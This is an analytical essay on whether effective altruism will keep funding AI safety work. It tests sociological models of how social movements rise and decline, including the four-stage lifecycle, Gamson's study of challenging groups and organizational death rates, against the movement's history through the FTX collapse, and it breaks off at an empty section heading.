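# How long will effective altruism sustain AI safety work? Forecasts from models of how social movements rise and decline

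## Effective altruism, AI safety and the question of durability

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members give money, choose careers and run organizations on that basis. AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Effective altruists began funding AI safety work when few others would, and many people who now do that work came to it through EA. In November 2022, EA lost one of its largest donors and much of its reputation because of a fraud. Since then, it has been unclear whether the movement will last and whether AI safety would suffer if it did not. Sociologists' models of how social movements rise and decline bear on both questions.

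### From giving pledges to AI safety

Effective altruism grew out of two projects that started separately. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell to evaluate charities with the methods they had used on investments. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a math problem and asking which causes save the most lives per dollar. Seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" by vote on 3 December 2011, while setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which now runs the movement's main conferences, online forum and group support.

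That date comes from *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019), which splits effective altruism into an intellectual project, working out how to do the most good with given resources, and a practical one, acting on the answer. It tentatively defines "good" as wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. The definition doesn't require anyone to give a particular amount, and it doesn't name a cause. Someone who comes to think that preventing pandemics does more good than handing out bednets is supposed to switch. So support for AI safety is a conclusion that effective altruists have reached, and in principle they could reach a different one.

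To compare causes they ask about scale (how much good would solving the whole problem do?), tractability (how much of it would extra effort solve?) and neglectedness (how few resources does it already receive?). In the usual formal version each becomes a ratio, so that the three multiply:

- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
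- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

The middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness has a surprisingly large effect on this figure. An extra $1 million raises the resources of a $10 million field by 10%, but those of a $1 billion field by only 0.1%. If scale and tractability are equal, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

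In the early 2010s AI safety scored very well on effective altruism's test of scale, tractability and neglectedness. Effective altruists thought that human extinction might be at stake, and hardly anyone worked on the problem. But a cause becomes less neglected, and so scores lower, as its funding grows. An effective altruist who applies the test consistently should leave a field that others have come to fund, unless the estimate of its scale or tractability has risen.

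Much of the case for AI safety rested on longtermism, which Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, explains as the belief that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that this belief was part of the movement from the beginning. Outsiders often took it for a late turn away from global poverty. Gleiberman spent four years observing the movement's online forums and analysed 4,836 texts by its leaders, members and funders. In one of them, from 2012, MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tend to arrive worried about poverty or animal suffering and then often accept the arguments about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. On Gleiberman's reading, the movement emphasised giving to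 the poor in public, while its core concerns were AI and extinction.

The documents are better evidence for the early date than for the charge of strategic ambiguity, since the leaders wrote on public forums. They also show when AI safety became official policy. By 2016 it was a priority area for Open Philanthropy, a GiveWell offshoot that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The career adviser 80,000 Hours has put AI and other existential risks at the top of its list of pressing problems since the same year. Scribner reports that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

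AI has never taken most of the movement's money, though. CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that AI safety gets the most emphasis of any cause but that global health has received much more funding for years. He also called it "false to say EA is AI safety" in the same report, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Robinson has a reason to stress this while the movement is under attack over AI, but an earlier breakdown of the movement's giving by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also shows more going to global health (44%) than to risks from AI (10%).

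### The collapse of FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist in business. As a young man he had planned to work on animal welfare, but MacAskill suggested "earning to give" instead, or making as much money as possible to donate it. In May 2022 MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried had an estimated $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it. The FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022, gave more than $190 million within the year to work on AI, biological weapons and other long-term risks, and to CEA itself. People in the field expected it to supply as much as 40% of the movement's longtermist grants in 2022. These figures appear in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?*, written in the weeks after FTX's collapse.

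In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them, because much of the money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The exchange filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried lost almost all of his fortune. The Future Fund's staff, including MacAskill, resigned. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

When FTX collapsed, AI safety lost one major donor just as the other, Open Philanthropy, was growing cautious. Charities working on malaria or deworming were less affected because they had never depended on FTX; GiveWell directed $529 million to its recommended charities in 2021. The groups that had counted on the Future Fund worked mostly on long-term risks, including AI, and had few other sources of funding. On 10 November Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments and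 hoped it would end within a month or so. Open Philanthropy also had less money to draw on, because a fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had helped cut Moskovitz's net worth from $21 billion to $12 billion in a year.

The scandal hurt the reputation of every effective altruist cause, because the damage attached to the movement's name. Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that talk of ethics had been partly a way to build a reputation, and Axios' *The hit to effective altruism* concluded that the movement had done more for him than he had done for it. The scandal also affected how people saw the movement's ideas. Bankman-Fried became a notorious example of earning to give, and Inside Philanthropy predicted that donors would doubt longtermists' ability to foresee the distant future when they had missed a fraud at their own main funding source. That criticism is a bit unfair,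 since many professional investors missed the fraud too, but it was bound to last. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile essay, claims that scandals of this kind led many effective altruists to renounce the name. This is plausible, but the essay gives no count, and people who renounce the name may still do the work.

### Is effective altruism a social movement?

Sociologists built their models of decline to explain social movements, so it matters whether effective altruism is one. Broadly, a social movement is a sustained, organized collective effort to bring about or resist social change. *The concept of social movement* (Diani, 1992) offers a more precise definition, based on a comparison of how leading scholars from four schools of research defined the term. They largely agreed that a movement is an informal network of people, groups and organizations who are engaged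 in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity.

Effective altruism is a network. It has no leader, and CEA supports it without directing it. GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving set their own priorities. It also has a shared identity, seen in the pledge, the conferences and the forum, where a post titled *Effective altruism as a social movement* argues that the label fits because members pursue shared goals through collective action. Diani adds that opponents and other outsiders must also recognize the identity. The Trump administration did so in September 2026, when the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

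Conflict is the element that effective altruism fits least clearly. Few people oppose bednets, but campaigns against caging hens do have opponents, and MacAskill credits the community with sparing 360 million hens from cages in 2016 alone. Effective altruism has also entered electoral politics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes Flynn, the movement's first candidate for office, who lost a Democratic primary in Oregon that year. People who favor tougher AI regulation now also have many opponents.

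Effective altruism fits other definitions less well, several of which are listed in Commons Library's *What is a social movement?* Charles Tilly and Sidney Tarrow look for public performances such as marches and petitions, and for repeated displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Doug McAdam writes of "excluded groups" that seek leverage by noninstitutional means. Effective altruists rarely march, and they fund research, advise governments and take jobs in the institutions they want to influence. It would also be hard to call them excluded. A 2024 survey cited by Forlini found that members were mostly male (68.8%), white (75%) and highly educated, with an average age of 32. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott study effective altruism as a philanthropic movement whose advocates include prominent technology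 entrepreneurs.

Effective altruism is also small, though its size depends on who counts as a member. By a narrow count, about 7,000 people are active in the community. Giving What We Can has about 11,500 pledgers. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, a defense published in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, Jamil (2026) refers to tens of thousands of people, including those who donate through evaluators such as GiveWell.

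Effective altruism doesn't hold marches, but Diani's definition of a social movement doesn't require protest, because protest matters only marginally in movements that aim at personal or cultural change. Giugni and Grasso give protest a larger role in *Social Movements*, but even they say only that movements engage in it "primarily – but not exclusively". On balance, effective altruism qualifies as a movement, though its reliance on a few large donors is unusual and affects what anyone can predict about it. A movement that relies on volunteers and turnout weakens when people stop coming, whereas one funded by a few fortunes can lose a large share of its budget in a week, as happened in 2022, or carry on for years as its membership shrinks because a single donor stays committed.

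### What a forecast could be about

"Effective altruism is finished" might mean that people no longer use the name, that its donors have stopped funding AI safety, or that AI safety work itself has dwindled. Diani warns against confusing a movement with the organizations in it, and these three predictions should likewise be kept separate, because each can be measured on its own.

| Subject of the forecast | What to measure | What can mislead |
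|---|---|---|
| The effective altruist label and community | Attendance at EA Global, the main conference series; new Giving What We Can pledges each year; how many people call themselves effective altruists in surveys | Bad publicity can draw the curious to events. Pledges run for life, so the total can go on rising after recruitment has slowed |
| The movement's AI commitment: the money, people, organizations and public advocacy it supplies to AI safety | Grants to AI safety from donors the movement recruited or advises; staff at the organizations those donors support; the public campaigning those organizations do | A few donors' share prices can move the total. People who came through the movement may deny any tie to it |
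| The AI safety field | Spending and staff from every source, including governments and AI companies; laws and technical standards | Companies can relabel ordinary product work as safety |

The AI commitment is the hardest of these to count. Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among the early staff and funders of the AI company Anthropic, yet neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Counting only people who call themselves effective altruists would miss much of the work the movement started, while counting everyone who ever attended a meeting would credit it with far too much. The workable rule is to trace money and organizations to their origin and treat individual careers as weaker evidence. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, points out that many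 members, including some who work in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone, so the loudest warnings are also a poor gauge of how much the movement as a whole is doing.

Some people who want to lead the field want no connection to effective altruism. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, calls on "humanists" to take over, arguing that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies. If that happened, work on AI risk could expand while effective altruism's part in it shrank.

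Suppose that by 2032 EA Global has closed, new pledges have fallen by 90%, and almost nobody under thirty uses the name "effective altruist". The donors whom the movement recruited years earlier have also dropped the name, but they still give $500 million a year to AI safety. Annual spending on it by governments and companies has risen from $500 million to $5 billion. A forecast that the effective altruist community would end would be correct, but a forecast that its commitment to AI safety would end would be wrong, because the donors' giving never fell, although their share of the field's funding dropped from a half to an eleventh. A forecast that AI safety would decline with the movement would also be wrong, because the field's total funding grew more than fivefold.

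## The four-stage model and effective altruism's history

Introductory sociology textbooks often divide the life of a social movement into four stages: emergence, coalescence, bureaucratization and decline. If effective altruism follows this pattern, knowing its current stage would give some idea of what will happen next to the movement and the AI safety work it funds. This method only works if two people looking at the same year would name the same stage.

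### The stages

During emergence, many people dislike some policy or condition, but they act individually, by complaining to friends or writing to a newspaper. *Four Stages of Social Movements* (Christiansen, 2024) uses the American civil rights movement of the early 1950s as an example. The NAACP and similar organizations already existed, but they acted as agitators, raising awareness of segregation without yet running sustained mass campaigns. Emergence ends when people with the same grievance find each other and organize, which often never happens. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools and the 1955 arrest of Rosa Parks on a Montgomery bus pushed civil rights supporters to organize.

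During coalescence, scattered sympathizers become an organized movement. They agree on what is wrong and who is responsible, and leaders emerge and choose a strategy. The movement may also hold mass demonstrations to show its strength. The Montgomery bus boycott and the lunch-counter sit-ins are examples of this stage. Coalescence is hard to sustain because it depends on excitement and volunteers get tired, so the movement either dies out or hires staff.

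Hiring marks the start of bureaucratization. Paid staff with specialist skills take over the daily work, the movement's organizations coordinate their strategy, and their leaders get regular access to politicians. Christiansen's example is the gay rights movement, where formal organizations such as the Human Rights Campaign now do much of what demonstrators once did. Howard Community College's textbook chapter *Social Movements* notes that movements may achieve less once they give up disruption for conventional lobbying. But a movement that never bureaucratizes may run out of money. Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against economic inequality, never reached this stage. Its Los Angeles camp had 27 committees, according to an organization chart reproduced in Open Oregon's *10.4 Stages of Social Movements*, but Occupy had no formal organization with paid staff.

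Decline is the end of mass mobilization. It need not mean failure, and Christiansen lists five ways in which it can happen.

### Five routes of decline

A movement may decline because it succeeds. American campaigners for women's suffrage won the vote in 1920, and their movement wound down. Movements with narrow, local goals, such as stopping a new airport, have the best chance of outright success. Some organizations take up a new cause after they succeed. The March of Dimes, founded in the late 1930s to fight polio, turned to birth defects once there was a vaccine.

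Movements that fail usually do so because of internal problems. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a large American student group that opposed the Vietnam War, grew faster than its open structure could handle. Factions formed, some of which worked for outside organizations. Its most committed members also became so alike, and so absorbed in the movement, that newcomers couldn't fit in. Christiansen calls this second problem encapsulation.

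Co-optation happens when the institutions a movement set out to change absorb its members or leaders. A leader may take a job with the movement's target, hoping to change it from the inside, and end up sharing its values. Christiansen gives no historical example, but the US Populist Party is a good one. It formed to challenge both major parties, but in 1896 it backed the Democrats' presidential candidate, William Jennings Bryan, who had taken up its demand for silver money. It never recovered as a separate force.

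Repression is when authorities make it harder or riskier to take part in a movement. In June 1989, Chinese troops killed student protesters in Tiananmen Square and ended a wave of protest. Mainstreaming is when the movement's concern becomes ordinary. US authorities brutally repressed the labor movement for many years, but federal law now guarantees most workers the right to bargain collectively.

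These routes overlap a lot. SDS also suffered police spying and arrests, and F. D. Miller, whose study Christiansen draws on, thinks its early success helped to destroy it. So a sociologist could classify SDS as an example of failure, repression or success, depending on which cause they think mattered most.

### Blumer, Mauss and Tilly

The model goes back to Herbert Blumer, a Chicago sociologist who named four phases: social ferment, popular excitement, formalization and institutionalization. At about the same time, Lyford Edwards (1927) and Crane Brinton (1938) looked for a common lifecycle in the great revolutions. Beck, in *Revolutions*, calls them "natural historians" for this reason.

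Blumer's first three phases closely match the modern stages, but in his last phase the movement becomes an institution with a fixed structure and permanent personnel. The textbooks end with decline, which is a very different forecast because an institution can last for a century. The term "institutionalization" is also confusing, because Christiansen treats it as another word for decline, while OpenStax's *21.2 Social Movements* uses it for the third stage, when a movement has paid staff and no longer needs volunteers. A long-established organization with paid staff is therefore in the third stage according to OpenStax but in the last stage according to Blumer.

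Blumer's generation also knew much less about how movements end than about how they begin. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald found in *Social Movements* (1988) that before 1970 most sociologists wrote mainly about why movements arise and very little about how they grow or decline. An exception was a school that followed single organizations over time. In 1966, two of its members, Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash, argued that such organizations can develop in several ways, against the prevailing view that a small elite must end up in control.

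Armand Mauss's *Social Problems as Social Movements* (1975) tried to fill the gap. Mauss treated social problems as a kind of movement, each with a "career", and gave particular attention to how these careers end. He concluded that movements rarely solve the problem they were about, but end anyway, in various ways, and often leave laws and norms behind. His five stages are incipiency, coalescence, institutionalization, fragmentation and demise. The glossary of Bloomsbury's *Social Problems and Social Movements* uses the same five. It defines fragmentation as a break-up, typically after some success, over whether the movement has achieved its essential goals. It also adds an optional revival stage.

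OpenStax credits the four stages to Blumer and to Charles Tilly, a leading historical sociologist. Open Oregon adapted its chapter from OpenStax and repeats the credit. This is a mistake. Tilly (1978), in *From Mobilization to Revolution*, sets out five components of collective action, which aren't stages:

- interests: what a group stands to gain or lose from other groups
- organization: the parts of its structure that affect its capacity to act
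- mobilization: how it gains collective control of resources such as money, labor or votes
- opportunity: its relationship with the world around it
- collective action: people acting together for common ends

All five can rise or fall at any time and in any order, whereas coalescence has to follow emergence. Tilly describes a seven-step revolutionary sequence, from the gradual mobilization of challengers to the return of routine government, but he immediately adds that he isn't proposing a new "natural history" in the style of Edwards or Brinton. He also says the book will generally avoid analyzing social movements as such. Christiansen quotes a later remark by Tilly about models in which the same sequences keep recurring: "That would be a convenient world for theorists, but it does not exist."

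### Effective altruism, 2009 to 2025

The table below applies the four stages to effective altruism. It gives two defensible codings for each period and the indicator behind each coding.

| Date | Event | Stage it suggests, and indicator | Rival coding, and indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Ord and MacAskill launch Giving What We Can | Emergence: no common name or strategy links its members to GiveWell's donors | Coalescence: it already has leaders, members and a pledge |
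| 2011 | 80,000 Hours opens; a vote settles on the name "effective altruism" | Coalescence: supporters gain a shared identity | Bureaucratization: the vote names a new umbrella organization, CEA |
| 2012–16 | Moskovitz and Tuna become major funders; Open Philanthropy takes shape and makes AI a priority | Bureaucratization: salaried grantmakers choose projects | Coalescence: the movement is still settling its strategy |
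| January–October 2022 | Peak: the FTX Future Fund gives on a large scale; the movement's first candidate runs for Congress | Bureaucratization: professional funding is at its height | Coalescence: new leaders try a new, political strategy |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses; the Future Fund's staff resign | Decline: a major donor is gone | Bureaucratization: CEA, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy keep working |
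| 2023–24 | The community contracts | Decline: fewer people take part | Bureaucratization: paid staff carry on the work |
| 2025 | The community grows again; Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving | Coalescence, for a second time: new people join | Bureaucratization: the same organizations still run on paid staff |

Each of the seven periods has two possible codings, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possible histories. Only 8 of them fit the rule that a movement may skip a stage but can never return to an earlier one, and all 8 code every period from November 2022 onwards as bureaucratization, the third stage. Because the movement grew in 2025, neither coding for that year is decline, so if it was declining in 2023, it later returned to an earlier stage. Anyone who believes in a fixed order therefore has to conclude that the collapse of FTX was a setback within the third stage and that effective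 altruism's decline hasn't started yet.

That conclusion is a bit odd, since most people would call the loss of a main donor followed by two years of contraction decline. The alternative is to relax the order of the stages. Christiansen does this by allowing movements to skip stages, go backwards or be in two stages at once, and notes that activists revived SDS in the early 2000s. Bloomsbury's revival stage has a similar effect. The relaxed model probably describes movements more accurately, but it no longer rules out any of the 128 histories.

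The forecast for AI safety work depends on which stage effective altruism is coded as being in. If it has been in the bureaucratization stage since about 2016, its commitment to AI safety depends on professional grantmakers and staff, and meeting attendance is a poor measure of that commitment. If decline began in 2022, the growth in 2025 may be a brief recovery in a movement that is recruiting fewer of the people who might later fund or do AI safety work. If the movement is in a second coalescence, a new group is forming around a new strategy, and past support for AI safety is weaker evidence of what that group will do.

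There is some evidence for each reading, and none of it contradicts the rest. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a critical essay published after the FTX collapse, describes a movement with more resources than ever, which fits bureaucratization better than decline. The essay also says the movement is in the middle of a sweeping change of program, from global poverty to AI and other threats to humanity, which sounds like a second coalescence. Gleiberman's evidence that these concerns were there from the beginning makes the change look smaller. The case for decline comes from counting participants.

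### Where the fit fails

The model's first stage requires many people to be unhappy before anyone organizes them, and effective altruism didn't begin that way. Quillette traces it to an argument in a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, who compared failing to give to people in distant poverty with walking past a child drowning in a pond. MacAskill read the essay at 18. The movement's founders were well-off philosophers and financiers, and the people they wanted to help took no part in founding it. The founders' frustration with untested charities could count as discontent, but hardly anyone else shared it in 2007.

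Paid staff and large donors also arrived earlier than the four-stage model predicts. In the model, a movement forms an identity before it hires staff. GiveWell's founders were working on it full-time four years before effective altruism had a name. People who already ran organizations then chose the movement's name and identity as part of one organization's marketing, and used them to recruit a movement. In October 2011 MacAskill emailed the 80,000 Hours team to say that they needed a word for "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle". The team spent two months on the question and drew up a shortlist of 15 names.

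The sociologists who developed resource mobilization theory in the 1970s would not have been surprised that effective altruism had money early. They assumed there is always enough discontent to support a movement, and that movements differ mainly in the resources they can gather. McAdam and colleagues note that, on this view, movement organizations often survive by getting money from rich supporters. This describes effective altruism well, but the theory has no sequence of stages, so it can't be used to predict what comes next.

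The model also assigns a whole movement to one stage at a time, but effective altruism's causes have developed at different speeds. By 2016 GiveWell had been a professional charity evaluator for years, while AI safety was still a small field with few funders. A coder could reasonably put the movement's global health work in the bureaucratization stage and its AI safety work in coalescence, and an average of the two stages would not describe either cause accurately.

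Finally, effective altruism as a whole can't decline through success, because its goal of doing the most good has no end point, unlike a suffrage movement's goal of winning the vote. If effective altruists solved one problem, their principles would lead them to work on another, much as the March of Dimes moved on from polio. They could still stop supporting a single cause, such as AI safety, if they succeeded at it or believed they had, while the movement carried on.

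### A coding rule

Tilly criticizes the way researchers tested the theory that revolutions tend to happen when a sharp downturn follows a long improvement. They started from a known revolution, searched backwards for a downturn, and then searched further back for an improvement. They almost always found both, which shows that the theory can fit the facts but doesn't reliably test it. Someone who already knows about November 2022 can make the same mistake with effective altruism, and will easily find bureaucratization before that month and decline after it.

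A fair test needs definitions that coders fix in advance. The first decision is what to follow. Tilly notes that a movement's beliefs, people and actions don't always change together, so a researcher has to decide which of them counts as the movement. The effective altruist community, its AI commitment and the AI safety field each need their own coding. For the community, a workable rule could be:

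1. Coalescence starts in the first year in which at least two separate organizations share a name and hold a joint event.
2. Bureaucratization starts in the first year in which paid staff do more than half the hours of organizing work.
3. Decline starts in the first of three consecutive years in which the number of active participants falls.
4. A movement that enters a stage before an earlier one, or returns to an earlier one, counts against the model.

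The thresholds are arbitrary, and they affect the result. Effective altruism contracted for two years, so under the three-year rule it never entered decline. Under a two-year rule, decline began in 2023, and the growth of 2025 counts against the model. Researchers should therefore set the thresholds using other movements before applying them to effective altruism. The second rule may put the stages in the wrong order regardless of what happened after 2022. If GiveWell belongs to the movement, paid staff may have done most of the organizing before 2011, which would place bureaucratization before coalescence.

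At least two people should then code each year's stage independently, using only documents written by the end of that year, and report how often they agree. If they often disagree, a forecast based on the stage is of little use. If they usually agree, their forecasts should still beat the guess that next year's stage will be the same as this year's, which is hard to do because stages usually last for years.

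The rule would also need a time limit for each stage, which neither Blumer's scheme nor the textbooks provide. Occupy's camp in New York lasted about two months, while the American campaign for women's suffrage ran from the 1840s to 1920. If the third stage can last two years or fifty, the forecast "effective altruism has bureaucratized and will decline next" is compatible with the movement funding AI safety until 2028 or until 2075.

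## How well stage models predict

A stage model can fit a movement's past closely and still be useless for forecasting. Fitting the past is much easier because the researcher already knows how the movement ended. A sociologist looking back at Students for a Democratic Society can see that it broke up because of factional fighting, but plenty of movements survive infighting just as bad. A forecaster has to predict the outcome in advance and then count the wrong predictions as well as the right ones.

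A forecast can be about a movement's duration (how many more years it will last), direction (whether it will grow, split or become more radical) or outcome (whether it will achieve its goals), and a model might predict one well and the others badly. Duration matters most to an AI safety organization that depends on grants from effective altruists, but stage models help least with it because they set no time limits.

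There is little research on how movements end. According to *Understanding the Death of Social Movement Organizations* (2014), recent discussions of demobilization, in which people and organizations drop out of a movement, rest on little systematic scholarship. The main statistical studies test parts of the stage model, such as whether bureaucratic groups win more often or whether paid staff keep a group alive, but not whether movements pass through the four stages in order.

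### Gamson's 53 challenging groups

The best-known study of outcomes is William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). It still has high standing among sociologists, and the American Sociological Association's *Critical Mass Bulletin* (2025) announced a two-day conference for its fiftieth anniversary. Gamson wanted to test the view that American politics is open to any group that organizes. As Giugni explains in *The outcomes of social movements* (1994), Gamson sampled 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, and whether those people gained new advantages during the challenge or afterward. The two answers combine into four possible outcomes.

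| Gamson's outcome | Accepted? | New advantages? | What it could look like for effective altruists working on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | Governments consult them and pass the safety rules they want |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | Governments consult them but pass nothing |
| Preemption | No | Yes | Governments pass the rules but shut them out |
| Collapse | No | No | Governments ignore both them and their proposals |

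Gamson uses "co-optation" more narrowly than the textbooks do, to mean that a group won recognition and nothing else, whether or not its leaders changed their views. Under preemption, the effective altruist label could fail while AI safety did well. These outcomes are harder to judge for AI safety than for a labor union, because a catastrophe that didn't happen is harder to observe than a pay rise.

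Gamson then looked for traits that successful groups shared. Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. Groups also did better if they offered members benefits that outsiders couldn't get, and if they were bureaucratic, centralized and free of factions. Groups that used violence tended to succeed, while groups that suffered it tended to fail. The historical period made little difference, although political crises seemed to matter. The result on bureaucracy supports the textbook idea that movements gain power when they professionalize.

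In 1980 Jack Goldstone reanalyzed the full data Gamson had published and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Goldstone objected to how Gamson had measured success and chosen the cases, many of which were trade unions. In the reanalysis, a group's organization and tactics had no effect on whether or when it succeeded. Goldstone concluded that success depended instead on broad national crises, which no protest group controls.

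Gamson defended the original findings in a reply that year, and other sociologists joined in. The argument was mostly about method, and Gamson later wrote that it had exposed different approaches to sociology in general. Later work was closer to Gamson's view, though not on every point. Frey and colleagues (1992) ran the analysis on three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's changes and one with their own. They found that groups were more likely to gain new advantages if they had no factions and did not aim to remove or replace their opponents. Steedly and Foley had found the same two factors important in 1979, along with having many allies. Frey and colleagues still thought Goldstone had a point, and called for a model that included both a group's strategy and the constraints it faced.

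None of this is a tested forecast. Steedly and Foley wrote equations to predict success, but they fitted them to the same 53 groups. With so few cases, some patterns will appear by chance. A researcher who checks 20 irrelevant traits at the usual 5% threshold should expect one to look significant. Morris Zelditch pointed out in 1978 that the cases may not be independent, since one group's success can depend on what happens to another.

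Findings from one setting may also not hold in another. Edward Shorter and Charles Tilly found that violent strikes in France tended to do better than peaceful ones, but David Snyder and William Kelly found the reverse in Italian strikes between 1878 and 1903. In *American Peace Movement Organizations*, Colwell and Bond (1994) judged most of Gamson's conclusions irrelevant to the peace groups they studied, because Gamson's groups were much larger. Effective altruism is also small, though it has far more money than most peace groups.

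Even if Gamson's results hold, it's hard to say what they predict for effective altruism. The movement's many causes count against it, but its AI safety work alone is close to a single issue. Most effective altruists want to restrain AI companies rather than replace them, which counts in the movement's favor. If Goldstone is right, most of this hardly matters, and the success of AI safety will depend more on whether a crisis makes governments act than on how effective altruists organize.

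### Which organizations die

An organization can survive for decades without achieving any of its goals, so evidence about survival has to be considered separately from evidence about success. Much of it comes from organizational ecology, which studies births and deaths in whole populations of organizations. One of the field's central ideas is the "liability of newness," the tendency of young organizations to die more often than old ones. Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that older organizations die less often because their settled routines make them more reliable, and that resistance to change therefore helps keep an organization alive.

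The number of similar organizations also affects each one's chance of survival. Glenn Carroll and Hannan found that as American labor unions became more numerous, each union's risk of death fell at first because unions had become familiar and accepted. Beyond a certain number, the risk rose because unions were competing for the same resources. Something similar could happen to AI safety organizations. Early on, each new one makes the field look more respectable to donors and recruits, but later they may compete for the same few grants.

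The statistical evidence that paid staff help a movement last, as stage models claim, is surprisingly weak. Debra Minkoff's 1993 study estimated how the characteristics of American women's and racial-ethnic organizations affected their risk of death between 1955 and 1985. *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009* (Kim 2012) reports that Minkoff found no significant relationship between paid staff and mortality. Edward Walker and John McCarthy (2010) found none among poor people's organizations either. These studies could have missed a small effect, but they should have detected a large one.

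Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo (1995) studied American peace groups as the Cold War ended, using two surveys that Colwell and Bond describe. Colwell drew the sample from a 1987 directory of 7,700 groups, taking all 492 eligible groups with a yearly budget of at least $30,000 and a random 5% of the rest (346 groups). The first survey, in 1988, got replies from 56% of the larger groups it reached and 43% of the smaller ones. A check for bias found little difference between the groups that replied and those that didn't. The second survey, in 1992, went to every group that had answered the first.

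Edwards and Marullo compared the groups that had disappeared by 1992 with those that had continued. Across the whole sample, small groups and groups with little public legitimacy were more likely to disappear. So were "adolescent" groups, which had used up their early enthusiasm but hadn't yet built anything stable. The pattern differed between national groups, larger local groups and small local groups. Edwards and Marullo had expected professional staff to protect a group, but among small local groups, moderately professionalized ones disappeared more often than those run entirely by volunteers. One possible reason is that a group with one salary to pay can go broke, while a group of volunteers can meet less often.

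Kim, whose thesis Edwards supervised, took a 2003 survey of local environmental groups in North Carolina, checked which of them still existed in 2010, and analyzed volunteer and staffed groups separately. The factors that predicted which groups would die out were very different for the two types. So a single lifecycle model is probably too simple to cover all movement organizations, and evidence about volunteer groups may not apply to effective altruism's AI safety organizations, most of which have paid staff.

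Case studies fit the stage model better. Suzanne Staggenborg (1989) compared two women's groups in Chicago. The one that set out to be stable and well funded became more bureaucratic, survived and won some policy changes. But it also narrowed its goals and became less able to adopt new tactics. The other stayed decentralized and changed the culture more than the law. This is the pattern textbooks describe, but the study covered only two groups.

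### A yearly death rate for peace groups

The share of organizations that disbanded between the peace surveys can also be used to make a forecast. About 410 groups replied in 1988, and almost 250 of them replied again in 1992. The other 160 or so had either disbanded or not answered, so at most about 39% disbanded in those four years.

If the risk is the same every year, the yearly death rate is 1 − (1 − share dead)^(1/4). For a share of 39%, that is 1 − 0.61^(1/4), or about 11.6% a year, and 0.61^(10/4), or about 29%, of the groups would survive ten years. If only half of the groups that didn't reply had died, the yearly rate would be about 5.3%, and 58% would survive ten years. We don't know why some groups didn't reply, and changing the assumption about them in this way doubles the survival forecast.

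Assuming a constant risk causes a further error, because weak groups tend to die first and those that remain are hardier. Suppose that half of 100 groups have a 20% chance of dying each year and the other half have a 2% chance. After four years, about 67 are left. A forecaster who projects that rate of loss forward would expect 36 to survive ten years, but about 46 would. The peace surveys contain a hint of this kind of mixture. The post office returned as undeliverable the questionnaires sent to 6 of the 492 larger groups (1.2%) and 21 of the 346 smaller ones (6.1%).

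The period from 1988 to 1992 may also not have been typical. It was a bad time for peace groups, so a rate taken from it would be too pessimistic for a growing movement. For effective altruism, the bigger problem is that counting organizations treats them all as equal. Fifty small student groups could close without much effect on AI safety, while the loss of Coefficient Giving would be a disaster for many of the organizations it funds. A useful forecast of the movement's AI commitment would weight each organization by the money or staff it supplies. Coefficient Giving is so large that the forecast would then depend mostly on that one funder, and an average death rate is little help in predicting what will happen to a single organization.

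Spending and membership also moved in opposite directions among the peace groups. Median membership among the larger groups fell from 1,500 in 1988 to 1,000 in 1992, while median spending rose from $85,000 to $110,700. Inflation accounts for more than half of that rise, and the poorest groups may have dropped out of the second survey. Even so, the one-third drop in membership would have been a poor guide to the change in spending.

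### An estimate from age alone

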